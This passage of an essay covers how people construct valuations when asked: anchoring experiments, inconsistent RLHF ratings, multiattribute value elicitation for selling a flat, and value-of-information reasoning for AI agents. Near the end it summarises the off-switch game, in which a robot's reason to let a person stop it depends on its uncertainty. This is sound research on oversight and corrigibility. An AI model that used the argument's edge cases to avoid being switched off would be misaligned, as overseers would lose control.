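A 1979 study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suggests that people can rank things consistently without having any idea what they are worth in money. As *Valuing Environmental Resources* (Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1992) describes it, people judged the seriousness of the loss to society from a death by each of 34 causes. They did this by saying how many times greater or smaller each loss was than a standard loss, which was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for another.

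The two groups gave nearly the same multipliers, although people who had a dollar value in mind should have given multipliers 100 times larger when the standard was 100 times smaller. The average multiplier for a death from alcohol was 0.91 with the large standard and 0.89 with the small one, so the implied loss was $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. The groups also agreed closely on the order of the causes, with smoking and alcohol at the low end and pesticides and nuclear accidents at the high end. The correlation between the two groups across all 34 causes was 0.94.

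Gregory and colleagues acknowledge other possible explanations. People may have treated the standard as an arbitrary unit and ignored the dollar sign. But someone with a firm dollar figure in mind would have found the sign hard to ignore.

### Coherent arbitrariness

Few people have put a price on a death, so the result might hold only for unfamiliar questions. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec looked for the same pattern in ordinary shopping. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it. The students knew that either answer could require them to buy a product.

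The social security number was an anchor, a number that pulls later answers towards itself. These are the average maximum prices from the fifth of students with the lowest digits and the fifth with the highest:

| Product | Lowest digits | Highest digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |
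| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 |

Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this combination coherent arbitrariness, because the prices were sensible relative to one another but their overall level depended on an arbitrary anchor. Later replications have often found smaller anchoring effects.

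In five further experiments, the researchers used unpleasant sounds or drinks, which have no market price. In one, 132 people heard a 30-second scream through headphones. The researchers then asked some of them whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, and asked others the same question about 50 cents. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would take for 10, 30 or 60 seconds of the noise, nine times under the BDM mechanism. The 50-cent group asked for 60 cents on average, and the 10-cent group asked for 40. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not narrow over the nine rounds.

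Trading didn't remove the anchor's effect either. In another experiment, groups of six to eight students bid against each other for the chance to earn money by listening to sounds. Bids within each group became more alike, but the difference between high-anchor and low-anchor groups remained. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in the high-anchor groups and 8 cents in the low-anchor groups. This is a problem for Plott's hypothesis, because the students had experience, feedback and money at stake. A market can discourage inconsistent prices, because other people can profit from the inconsistency, but it doesn't discourage consistent prices that started from an arbitrary number.

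The order of questions also had a large effect. Students who began with a 100-second noise asked for $3.78 to listen to it, while those who reached it after pricing two longer noises asked for $2.01. Their first price depended only moderately on the length of the noise, but they set later prices by adjusting up or down from it.

These results weaken an inference economists often make, that people have stable preferences if they buy less when the price rises and ask for more when a job is longer. People can produce the same pattern by remembering what they said before and staying consistent with it. Suppose that Ana, before anyone asks, would find any floor between $300 and $500 reasonable. Her first offer is $400, which she could either accept or refuse. If she accepts, she will see no reason to refuse $420 next week, and if she refuses, she will see no reason to take $380. Either way, an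 agent using the random-utility formula would see consistent answers and grow more confident in its estimate, although the estimate would partly reflect how she happened to feel about the first offer. Ariely and colleagues also cite the economist Gary Becker's 1962 point that even shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would on average buy less of a good when its price went up.

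The anchor changed what people charged to listen to the noise without noticeably changing how much they disliked it. After pricing the noises, students in one experiment ranked them against annoyances such as missing a bus or having a blood test, and the anchor made no detectable difference to the ranking. In another, it did not significantly affect whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise. But anchors can also affect valuations that don't involve money. When people traded minutes of noise against a drink of Gatorade mixed with vinegar, those who had first considered three minutes put up with about twice as much noise to avoid the drink as those who had first considered one minute.

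### Preferences as memory

Weber and Johnson, in *Constructing Preferences from Memory*, propose that people answer a question about value by asking themselves a series of smaller questions and answering them from memory, mostly without noticing. The order of these questions matters because recalling one set of facts makes competing facts harder to recall for a while. An owner setting a price thinks first of the item's good points, which makes its drawbacks harder to recall, while a buyer may start with the drawbacks.

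The psychologist Stephen Hoch found such an effect when he had people list reasons for and against buying a product. They produced more reasons for whichever side came first, and those who began with reasons in favour were more likely to predict they would buy it. When Hoch left a gap between the lists and the prediction, the order of the lists no longer affected the prediction, as one would expect if the crowding-out is temporary.

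This suggests another explanation of the mug experiments. Owners and buyers could name different prices because they remember different things about the same mug, even if nobody especially dislikes losses or misunderstands the rules. Weber and Johnson add that people hold few memories under headings like "things that cost $400". In their pilot tests, people could quickly name the price of an air ticket but struggled to name something that cost a given sum. When buying and selling mugs in experiments, participants talked readily about the mug but hardly ever about what else they could do with the money. The evidence on this last point was preliminary, and Weber and Johnson offered the theory partly as a programme of research.

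On this view, people draw on their memories to form a valuation when they are asked for one. Ana's memories of her bicycle are real and fairly lasting, and they limit what she can sincerely say about it. The question affects which of those memories she consults, so her valuation can vary with the question.

### The ratings used to train AI models

Chatbot developers rely heavily on answers of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's replies, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and the developers train the chatbot to produce replies that the second model scores highly. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people construct many of these judgements when asked, and that some express no preference at all.

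They looked in two public datasets for cases where the same person had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In one dataset, the ratings in a fifth of 683 such pairs differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person rated an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In the second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for the same thing.

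Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by likely cause. They classed 57% as cases where the person had no real preference and 32% as constructed preferences. These are shares of the inconsistent answers only, and the sorting depended heavily on what each exchange was about, so they are weak evidence of how common constructed preferences are overall. When two requests meant the same thing, most ratings were fairly close, with 71% of pairs within 15 points of each other.

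The inconsistency still affected the totals. The less consistent raters also tended to rate requests as less harmful, and leaving them out reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Random errors would have been more likely to cancel out. The inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, which is evidence against carelessness as the explanation.

The 1979 study also suggests that someone who rates a greeting at 50 one day and 100 the next may like it equally both times but have no fixed idea of what 50 points means. If so, comparisons between replies should be more reliable than scores, though preference reversals suggest that the two methods can favor different replies.

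### Groceries and wilderness

The main objection is that all this evidence comes from odd tasks. People buying their weekly milk aren't first asked to think about their social security numbers, and if their valuations were as loose as the experiments suggest, household budgets would be chaotic. Valuations of goods that nobody trades also show some consistency. Gregory and colleagues note that surveys of what people would pay for environmental improvements came within about 50% of estimates based on behaviour, such as how far people travelled to visit a place.

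Gregory and colleagues accept the point about milk. They place goods on a continuum according to how much experience people have buying them. Groceries are at one end, followed by appliances, cars and houses. Clean air, wilderness and endangered species, whose value may have no link to money, are at the far end. The constructive view mainly concerns the far end and much of the middle. Hoeffler and Ariely's findings about practice are consistent with this continuum.

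Even people who regularly buy a good may have little practice at valuing it. Frederick and Fischhoff asked people what they would pay for small or large quantities of goods such as toilet paper, applesauce and tuna. When the same person priced both quantities, the gap between the two prices was 2.5 times as large as when different people priced each. Shoppers know that more rolls are worth more, but they are less sure what any particular number of rolls is worth. They rarely need to know in a shop, because the price is on the shelf and they only have to decide whether to pay it.

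The continuum makes the view more plausible but also harder to test. After seeing the results, a defender could call a thing familiar if people's answers about it were stable and unfamiliar if they weren't. To prevent this, researchers would have to measure familiarity separately, for instance by counting how often a person has bought or sold that kind of thing, and predict which answers will be unstable before collecting them.

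### What this means for the bicycle and the photographs

Ana's bicycle falls somewhere in the middle, so she probably has a range of acceptable prices rather than an exact floor. An agent can safely turn down $100 for her and accept $700. If her range runs from $300 to $500 and the offer is $320, the agent's question will help determine whether she accepts. Opening with "Would you take $250?" may produce a lower floor than letting her name a figure first, so the agent should wait for her figure. It should also record which question it asked first, and not count five consistent answers as five independent pieces of evidence. If she has two real offers, the agent should show her both rather than ask her to price each, because choosing between them is the decision she faces.

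The photographs are near the wilderness end. Ana would refuse $5,000 for them, and probably $50,000, but if the agent pressed her for a figure, her answer might depend mostly on which of those sums it had just mentioned. Her ranking is more reliable. She would say on any day that losing the pictures would be worse than losing the bicycle, so the agent can use that to decide what to protect first. It can also ask about things she does know, such as whether anyone else has copies and whether she would spend $60 and an hour on a second drive.

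## The view that structured questioning can form a sound valuation

Decision analysts can accept that people form valuations while answering questions, and treat this as a reason to ask better questions. Ana has to decide whether to sell even if she has never had a price in mind. A figure she reaches after thinking through everything that matters to her should serve her better than one she gives off the top of her head. Gregory and colleagues compared the analyst to an architect, who helps to build a valuation that the person can defend, rather than an archaeologist, who uncovers one that already exists.

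Gregory and colleagues criticised contingent valuation surveys for asking people to put a single sum on something as complicated as a cleaner lake. Many economists held that people can reliably value such a thing as a whole but not its separate parts. Gregory and colleagues thought the evidence supported the opposite view. People simplify when they face something complicated, and their overall judgements typically depend on fewer features than they say they used. The psychologist Robyn Dawes had reviewed this research in 1977, along with findings that simple combinations of people's judgements about the parts accurately predict the whole in cases where researchers already know the right answer. He recommended trusting values built up from parts more than judgements of the whole.

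### What a good procedure has to do

Gregory and colleagues believed that most environmental goods have no true dollar value, so they could not test a procedure by comparing its results with a true value. They proposed five criteria for judging the procedure itself.

A good procedure should cover all the reasons people have for valuing something. If an agent asks Ana only for the lowest price she would take for her flat, she may answer without thinking about when the buyer would pay. A long description doesn't solve this, because a survey booklet can contain pages of facts about a lake and still leave out what matters to people. Researchers first have to ask people what they care about.

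The procedure should also produce few refusals. In a 1990 study of air quality by Julie Irwin and others, 35% of people either refused to say what they would pay for an improvement or said they would pay nothing, although their other answers showed that they valued it highly. Gregory and colleagues suspected that many such people object to paying for damage that somebody else caused. They would therefore ask how valuable the improvement is and let voters or courts decide who pays. They conceded that some people find it repugnant to put any number on such things. For people who refuse to make a trade-off, *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017) suggests removing the options they find unacceptable and comparing the rest. Ana's agent could do this with her photographs by ruling out any plan that puts the only copy at risk.

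Another criterion is that the procedure should leave out irrelevant considerations. People might demand more for an oil spill if they detest the company responsible, but under the American law that Gregory and colleagues had in mind, blame has no bearing on what the damage is worth. An agent has less reason to filter its principal's answers. If Ana would rather not sell to a neighbour who has been rude to her, her reluctance is part of what the sale is worth to her.

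The fourth criterion is to keep facts and values separate. Biologists can estimate how many fish a pollutant will kill, and the public can say how much the loss matters, without either group needing the other's knowledge. Similarly, Ana doesn't need to know how long sales take in her district or how often banks turn buyers down, because the agent can find that out. But only she can say how much a month's delay matters to her.

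Finally, the procedure has to use the right question. Suppose a factory pollutes a lake. If local people are asked what they would pay to prevent it, their answers depend on their incomes, even though the factory will pay. If they are asked what they would accept as compensation, Gregory and colleagues argue, they have no reason to keep the figure low, because the damage has already happened and asking for less won't bring the lake back.

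### The building code

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, also compared measuring preferences to architecture, and argued that it needs a "building code". They described faults that can arise while people construct their preferences and offered guidelines for reducing them. The journal published two short commentaries alongside the paper, Schwarz's *Defensible Preferences and the Public* (1999) and Gregory's *Commentary on "Measuring Constructed Preferences"* (1999). In *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments*, a later attempt to put the code into practice, two managers of oyster habitats trained on unrelated problems and practised on a familiar decision before turning to their own.

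Payne and colleagues added that the right code depends on whether the purpose is to predict a choice or to design a good one. A shop that wants to forecast sales should question people in conditions like those in which they will buy, including the hurry and the advertisements, because helping them to think carefully would make the forecast worse. Someone who wants to help a person choose well should remove the hurry and the advertisements as far as possible.

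An agent could easily confuse the two purposes. Suppose it sends Ana offers by phone while she is at work, and she tends to accept the one with the highest price. A model trained on those choices may predict her next one very well. But if she would have picked an offer with an earlier date if she had thought for five minutes, the agent would serve her badly by acting on its prediction.

Helping people construct their valuations carefully creates a problem for surveys, because people who have spent a day with an analyst no longer resemble the rest of the public. Gregory and colleagues accepted this drawback. They proposed questioning fewer than 100 people, in three to ten groups chosen to cover the range of opinion, instead of the hundreds or thousands in an ordinary survey. An agent acting for one person doesn't have this problem, because her answers don't need to represent anyone else's.

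### Selling a flat

The standard method, multiattribute value theory, comes from the engineer Ralph Keeney and the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who described it in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs* (1975). It divides a valuation into parts, has the person judge each part, and adds up the results.

Suppose Ana has to sell her flat because she is moving abroad. Offers range from $300,000 to $320,000, and buyers can complete the purchase (pay and get the keys) in one to six months.

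The agent begins by listing Ana's objectives. Morton suggests asking what would distinguish a good choice from a bad one, and cites research showing that people are often unsure of their own objectives even in decisions that matter to them. Ana says she wants to get a good price, complete early and avoid paying for two homes at once. She wants to complete early partly to avoid paying for two homes, so if the agent listed both objectives it would count the delay twice. Keeney (1975), in *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, describes similar double counting at Woodward-Clyde, an engineering consultancy. Its planning committee had listed the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, all of whom were senior staff, but later dropped this objective because the firm's retained earnings and staff pay already covered it.

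Each objective needs an attribute, meaning a feature that shows how well an option does on that objective. Ana's attributes are the price in dollars and the time to completion in months. Choosing an attribute can be harder than it looks. Woodward-Clyde measured staff training by the average number of degrees per professional, counting a bachelor's degree as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three, and it set 2.25 as the ideal. Keeney and a vice-president of one of its companies worked out that if just a quarter of the professionals had only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates. The planners had chosen the number without picturing the staff it described, and once they saw what it implied, the target seemed too high to them.

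The agent also has to set a range for each attribute, wide enough to cover every realistic offer. Here the ranges are $300,000 to $320,000 and six months to one month.

The agent next builds a value function for each attribute, which gives the worst level a score of 0 and the best a score of 1. It can find the scores in between by midvalue splitting. For completion time, it looks for the time that divides the range into two improvements Ana values equally. It asks how much of the price she would give up to complete in three and a half months instead of six, and how much she would give up to complete in one month instead of three and a half. If she says $6,000 both times, three and a half months is the midvalue and scores 0.5. If she would give up $7,000 for the first improvement and $5,000 for the second, the agent tries a longer time. Once it has the midvalue, it can split each half in the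 same way to find the times that score 0.25 and 0.75.

Suppose every midvalue falls halfway along its range, for price as well as time. Both value functions are then straight lines:

- *v*<sub>price</sub> = (price − 300,000) / 20,000
- *v*<sub>date</sub> = (6 − months) / 5

The agent then uses swing weighting to find out how the two scores compare. It asks Ana to imagine the worst possible sale, at $300,000 in six months, and to say which attribute she would rather move to its best level. Morton explains this with a story about a fairy godmother who offers wishes but isn't sure how many she can grant. Ana chooses price, so the swing in price gets 100 points. She says the swing from six months to one is worth 60% as much to her, so it gets 60. Dividing each by the total of 160 gives weights of 0.625 for price and 0.375 for time.

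The weights apply to these particular swings. Morton considers it meaningless to ask how important money is compared with time without specifying how much of each, though people readily answer such questions. Woodward-Clyde's planners set their first weights without considering the ranges, and Keeney lists this omission among the shortcomings of their work.

Suppose a new buyer offers $340,000, which doubles the price range from $20,000 to $40,000. The price swing is now worth twice as much to Ana, so if it still gets 100 points, the date swing should get 30 instead of 60. Completing five months earlier would still be worth $12,000 to her, since 30% of $40,000 equals 60% of $20,000. If she kept the date swing at 60 points because time matters "60% as much as money", the agent would calculate that she was willing to give up $24,000 to complete five months earlier.

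The agent can now score any offer by multiplying each attribute's score by its weight and adding the results. In general,

*v*(*x*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*v*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*v*<sub>2</sub>(*x*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>*v*<sub>n</sub>(*x*<sub>n</sub>),

where *x*<sub>i</sub> is the offer's level on attribute *i*. These are the scores for three offers:

| Offer | Price score | Date score | Total |
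| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $320,000 in six months | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.625 |
| $308,000 in one month | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.625 |
| $313,000 in three months | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.631 |

Totals like these mean little to most people, so the agent should convert them into money, which analysts call pricing out. The full $20,000 range in price contributes 0.625 to the total and the full five-month range in date contributes 0.375, so the five months are worth 0.375 / 0.625 × $20,000 = $12,000, or $2,400 a month. The first two offers tie because $308,000 plus $12,000 is $320,000. The offer of $313,000 in three months gains $7,200 for being three months earlier than the slowest, so it is worth $320,200 and wins by $200.

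Pricing out works for attributes that have no units of their own. *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* (Smith and Dyer, 2021) gives the example of a young doctor choosing between jobs at medical schools. She would be equally happy with $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, if the jobs were equally prestigious and the salaries were adjusted for the cost of living. So living in Los Angeles is worth $20,000 a year more to her than living in Ann Arbor.

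Before using the numbers, the agent should check them for consistency. It can ask Ana whether she would be equally happy with $308,000 in one month and $320,000 in six. If she says she would much prefer the quick sale, either 60 points was too few or she has thought of something she didn't mention earlier. The agent should show her the two answers and let her decide which to change, rather than adjust the weights on its own until the conflict disappears. More attributes allow more checks. Gregory and colleagues give the example of someone who says that one swing is twice as good as a second, and the second four times as good as a third. The analyst then asks whether the first is really eight times as good as the third.

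The last step is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the numbers a little to see whether the decision changes. The three-month offer's $200 lead depends on the straight line for dates. If Ana's midvalue were three months instead of three and a half, completing in three months would be worth $6,000 to her instead of $7,200, and $320,000 in six months would be better by $1,000. So the agent should ask her more about that part of the range. If the choice were between $315,000 in one month and $320,000 in six, the quick sale would be better as long as the date swing deserved more than 25 points, so it wouldn't matter whether Ana's 60 should have been 50 or 70.

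### When adding is legitimate

Adding the scores assumes that the attributes don't interact in certain ways. Smith and Dyer explain that, with three or more attributes, some additive value function will rank the options correctly if and only if the attributes are mutually preferentially independent, meaning that a person's trade-offs among any group of attributes don't depend on the levels of the others. For example, if some buyers would also take Ana's furniture, the amount she would give up to complete the sale a month earlier should be the same whether or not the buyer takes it.

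Morton gives an example where this fails. A house buyer likes having a park or a swimming pool nearby, but cares much less about the pool if there is already a park. Adding a score for each would overrate a house near both. The remedy is often to find the reason behind the two wishes. If the buyer wants somewhere to exercise, a single attribute for nearby places to exercise can replace both.

With only two attributes, as in the sale of the flat, preferential independence isn't enough. Mathematicians have stated the extra requirement in several ways, including the corresponding-tradeoffs condition and the Reidemeister condition. Suppose Ana makes three statements:

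1. At the top of the price range, completing in five months instead of six would just make up for getting $318,000 instead of $320,000.
2. Completing in one month instead of two would make up for the same drop, from $320,000 to $318,000.
3. At the bottom of the range, completing in five months instead of six would just make up for getting $300,000 instead of $301,500.

The first two statements imply that the two one-month improvements are worth the same to her. If adding is legitimate, completing in one month instead of two must also make up for the drop from $301,500 to $300,000. The condition requires that whenever three such statements hold, the fourth does too.

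It could easily fail. Suppose Ana could not afford to buy a home abroad with less than $305,000, and would have to rent one that is not available for three months. At a price below that, she would gain nothing from completing in one month instead of two, but she would still prefer completing in five months to completing in six. No weighted sum of scores could represent her preferences. The agent would have to use a different rule for low prices, or replace the completion date with her moving date as an attribute.

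Smith and Dyer show that even when a correct sum exists, the usual questions may fail to find it. The agent asked Ana how much money she would give up for each improvement in the date. Most analysts instead leave out the other attribute and ask only which level would give half the improvement. That question is about how strongly a person prefers one thing to another, and some theorists doubt that it means anything. The economist Mark Machina wrote that he would respond to such a question by asking what it meant.

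The shortcut also assumes difference independence, meaning that an improvement in one attribute is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. Smith and Dyer imagine a person for whom the value of a life is its quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the square root of its length in years and by a factor for income. If an analyst asks which quality is halfway between 0.2 and 1, the natural answer is 0.6, but the exact method gives 0.447. With 50 years to live, this person would give up 40 of them to raise the quality from 0.2 to 0.447, and the same 40 to raise it from 0.447 to 1. The answers differ because better health is worth more to someone who has longer to enjoy it. An analyst who added up the natural answers for each attribute could rank some lives in the wrong order.

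Smith and Dyer know of only one application of the exact method, and doubt that the people in it really considered both attributes. They think the exact questions would be too hard for most people. The questions are easier when one of the attributes is money, as in Ana's case, but pricing out assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same across the whole range. That is reasonable for a difference of $20,000 in the price of a flat, but would be less so if the lowest offers left Ana unable to repay her mortgage.

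### When the outcome is uncertain

Abbas (2010) explains in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* that a value function is enough when each option has a single certain outcome. Options with several possible outcomes require a utility function, which also reflects how a person feels about risk. Keeney gave the lack of a utility function as another shortcoming of Woodward-Clyde's first attempt, since the firm wanted to compare policies whose results it could not foresee.

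Suppose a buyer offers Ana $320,000, but there is an even chance that the bank will refuse the mortgage, in which case she will have to sell to someone else for $300,000. The average price is $310,000. The agent asks what certain price would be as good as taking the chance, and she says $307,000, which is her certainty equivalent. She would give up $3,000 on average to avoid the risk. If $300,000 has a utility of 0 and $320,000 a utility of 1, then $307,000 has a utility of 0.5, although its score on the value function is only 0.35. The agent can find more points on the utility curve by asking for her certainty equivalents for other gambles.

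This method gives misleading results if people don't treat an even chance as even. The tradeoff method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe published in 1996, avoids the problem by asking people to compare one gamble with another. Suppose a coin toss determines the price of Ana's flat. Under plan A, she gets $300,000 for heads and $290,000 for tails. Plan B pays only $280,000 for tails but more for heads. The agent raises plan B's payment for heads until Ana finds the two plans equally good, which happens at $312,000. It then raises plan A's payment for heads to $312,000 and repeats the question, and this time she finds the plans equally good at $326,000.

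Both times, the higher payment for heads made up for the same $10,000 loss on tails. Going from $300,000 to $312,000 must therefore add as much to her utility as going from $312,000 to $326,000. This holds even if she gives heads more or less weight than its probability warrants, because she gives it the same weight in both questions. The method works like midvalue splitting, with the payment for tails taking the place of the second attribute.

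Utility questions get much harder when there are many attributes. In *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs*, Keeney (1975) assessed a utility function with eleven attributes, including deaths, radioactive waste and the amount of electricity generated. He set out the dialogue in detail and explained why he asked various questions. Morton prefers not to ask about gambles when outcomes are fairly certain, since many people find such questions confusing and irrelevant.

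### Could the result be a consistent artefact?

A sceptic can accept that this procedure produces orderly numbers and still doubt that they describe anything. Suppose the agent had happened to mention a neighbour whose sale took a year and turned out well, and Ana had therefore given the date swing 40 points instead of 60. The five months would be worth $8,000, so $312,000 in one month would tie with $320,000 in six. If she based her later answers on her first one, they could pass every consistency check, just as they did with 60. This would be another case of what Ariely and colleagues called coherent arbitrariness. Removing contradictions might leave that arbitrariness in place and make it harder to notice, because a table of weights looks more authoritative than a guess.

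Gregory and colleagues admitted that their method would affect people's values and that they could not know exactly how. They argued that every method does so, and that theirs leaves a record anyone can examine. If Ana gives the date 60 points, she or a friend can ask why and change the number, whereas a single sum for her flat would not show what she took into account. Morton goes further and says that when objectives conflict there is no right answer to find, and that the aim is to help people explore the problem and reach a considered decision.

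Some evidence suggests that people use the method to reconsider their views. Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel, in *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, held two forums in West Germany, where members of the public gave their views on long-term energy policy both informally and through a multiattribute model. The two sets of results conflicted substantially, and the participants were eager to resolve the conflicts. They did so, moving towards more moderate policies in the process. This doesn't establish that their final views were better. They may have become more moderate because they had thought harder, or because scoring policies on many attributes makes compromises look attractive.

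The analysts' defence so far shows that the method is open to criticism, which is an advantage over a single unexplained figure, but it doesn't show that 60 points is a better answer than 40. Separating facts from values gives them a stronger reply. Suppose Ana will pay $1,800 a month in interest and charges on the flat until it sells, on top of her rent abroad. Five months' delay will then cost her $9,000. At 40 points she would be valuing the five months at only $8,000, which is a mistake unless she gains something by waiting. At 60 points she would be valuing them at $12,000, which leaves $3,000 for the worry and inconvenience of owning an empty flat in another country.

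As a related check, Gregory and colleagues recommend finding several exchange rates between points and dollars, although one is enough in theory. They suggest looking in parts of the problem where people know both what something is worth in money and how it scores. If the rates disagree, at least one of the judgements behind them is wrong.

No bill or bank statement can show whether $3,000 is the right price for Ana's worry, so the sceptic's objection applies fully to that part of her valuation of the flat. The $3,000 is a quarter of what she would give up for an early completion. For her photographs, the facts account for little more than the $60 drive. An analyst could help her think carefully about the rest of their value, but couldn't tell whether a dollar figure for it was too high or too low.

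## The view that an agent should act on its uncertainty about the valuation

An agent may be able to look after Ana's photographs without putting a dollar figure on them. Some AI researchers propose that it should assign probabilities to a range of possible valuations and use them to decide whether to act, ask her or leave the photographs alone. If the same action is best under every plausible valuation, the agent can go ahead. If the best action depends on the valuation, it should ask, provided the answer is likely to help Ana more than the interruption bothers her.

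### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes two faults in inverse reinforcement learning as a way to build a helpful machine. A robot that adopted the preferences of a person making coffee would want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have some. The method also assumes that she makes coffee as efficiently as she would alone. If she wanted the robot to learn, she would show it where the supplies are, and the robot would ask what the buttons do.

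They therefore defined a game with two players, a person and a robot. Both score points according to the person's reward function, but only she knows it. The robot starts with a prior, meaning a probability for each reward function she might have, and revises it as it watches her. Researchers now usually call this an assistance game because "cooperative" already had another meaning in game theory, as *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* explains.

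An example from Stuart Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), shows why a person might behave differently in front of such a robot. A woman values a paperclip at 49 cents and a staple at 51 cents. She can make two items, and the robot, having watched her, can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. If she did so here, the robot would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 more, for a total of $46.92. If she makes one of each instead, her own two items are worth two cents less, but the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, for a total of $51. Ana could teach her agent in the same way by mentioning that she very nearly accepted an offer she refused.

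In a companion paper, *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the same researchers asked when a robot would let a person stop it. The robot can act at once, propose the action and wait for permission, or switch itself off. Let *U* be what the action is worth to the person, compared with doing nothing. If she allows the action exactly when *U* is not negative, waiting can't do worse on average than either alternative. The robot still gets to do the good actions, and she stops the bad ones. The expected gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

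- the probability that *U* is positive, times its average size when it is
- the probability that *U* is negative, times its average size when it is, ignoring the minus sign.

The robot gains nothing by deferring if it is certain that the action is good or certain that it is bad. So its reason to defer comes from its uncertainty and its confidence that the person will choose well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

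### What a question is worth

An agent can use the same calculation to decide when to ask. Suppose someone offers $320 for Ana's bicycle, and the agent thinks her floor is $250 with probability 0.8 and $500 with probability 0.2. Selling would leave her $70 better off in the first case and $180 worse off in the second. On average, selling at once is worth 0.8 × $70 − 0.2 × $180 = $20. If the agent asks first and Ana answers correctly, it sells only when her floor is $250, which is worth 0.8 × $70 = $56. Asking is therefore worth $36, the expected loss from the bad sales it prevents.

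Suppose the agent is tidying her portable drive and finds a folder that looks like duplicates. Deleting it would save her $10, but there is a 2% chance that it holds the only copies of her photographs, a loss the agent estimates at $5,000. Deleting it immediately has an expected value of $10 − 0.02 × $5,000 = −$90. Asking first has an expected value of 0.98 × $10 = $9.80, since the agent would delete the folder only if it held duplicates.

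| Option | Selling the bicycle | Deleting the folder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | $20 | −$90 |
| Ask first | $56 | $9.80 |
| Leave it alone | $0 | $0 |
| Value of asking | $36 | $9.80 |

If the agent doesn't ask, its best choice is to leave the folder alone, so asking can gain only the $10 saving in 98% of cases, an expected value of $9.80. If an interruption costs Ana more than that, the agent should leave the files where they are and say nothing. The agent's $5,000 estimate doesn't have to be accurate. Leaving the folder alone is better than deleting it without asking as long as the loss would exceed $500, because a 2% chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of $10, the same as the saving. If the photographs were worth $50,000 to her, the question would still be worth $9.80.

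Ana may also answer wrongly because she misreads the message or is thinking of something else. If she answers wrongly one time in five, asking about the bicycle yields 0.8 × 0.8 × $70 − 0.2 × 0.2 × $180 = $37.60, and the value of asking falls from $36 to $17.60. Asking is better than selling at once as long as she answers wrongly less than about 39% of the time.

Mistakes matter far more for the folder. If she answers wrongly one time in five, asking and then obeying her is worth about −$12, so the agent would do better to leave the folder alone. Asking is worthwhile only if she is wrong less than about 9% of the time. The agent should therefore show her some of the pictures instead of asking whether to delete 400 duplicate files, especially because people who receive many such requests may start approving them without reading them.

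### The cost of interrupting

The idea of weighing a question's value against the burden of asking it is older than AI agents. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces it to Dennis Lindley in 1956 and to Ronald Howard, who wrote about the value of information the same year he named decision analysis. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents built on large language models and tested it on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility where asking questions carried a high penalty.

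A common alternative is for the agent to ask whenever its confidence falls below some threshold. With a threshold of 90%, Ana's agent would ask about the bicycle, where it is 80% sure, but delete the folder without asking, because it is 98% sure. A confidence threshold ignores the stakes, so the agent fails to ask about the folder, where a mistake could do her more harm.

The number of questions an agent asks is also a poor measure of how much they burden the person. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a budget of interruptions and adds one penalty for questions that are hard to read and another for questions whose answers are unlikely to help. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that if asking carries any penalty, an agent that is certain what its principal wants will never ask.

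The agent also needs to keep the 2% separate from the $5,000. If Ana copies her photographs this afternoon, the loss shrinks to almost nothing, but the estimate of what is in the folder remains useful. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives conditions under which it is best to train software to estimate probabilities without using anyone's preferences, and to apply the preferences afterwards. Gans finds that building the preferences in can be better when people struggle to apply them correctly, but there is less need for this when the agent does the arithmetic itself.

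### Obeying an answer and learning from it

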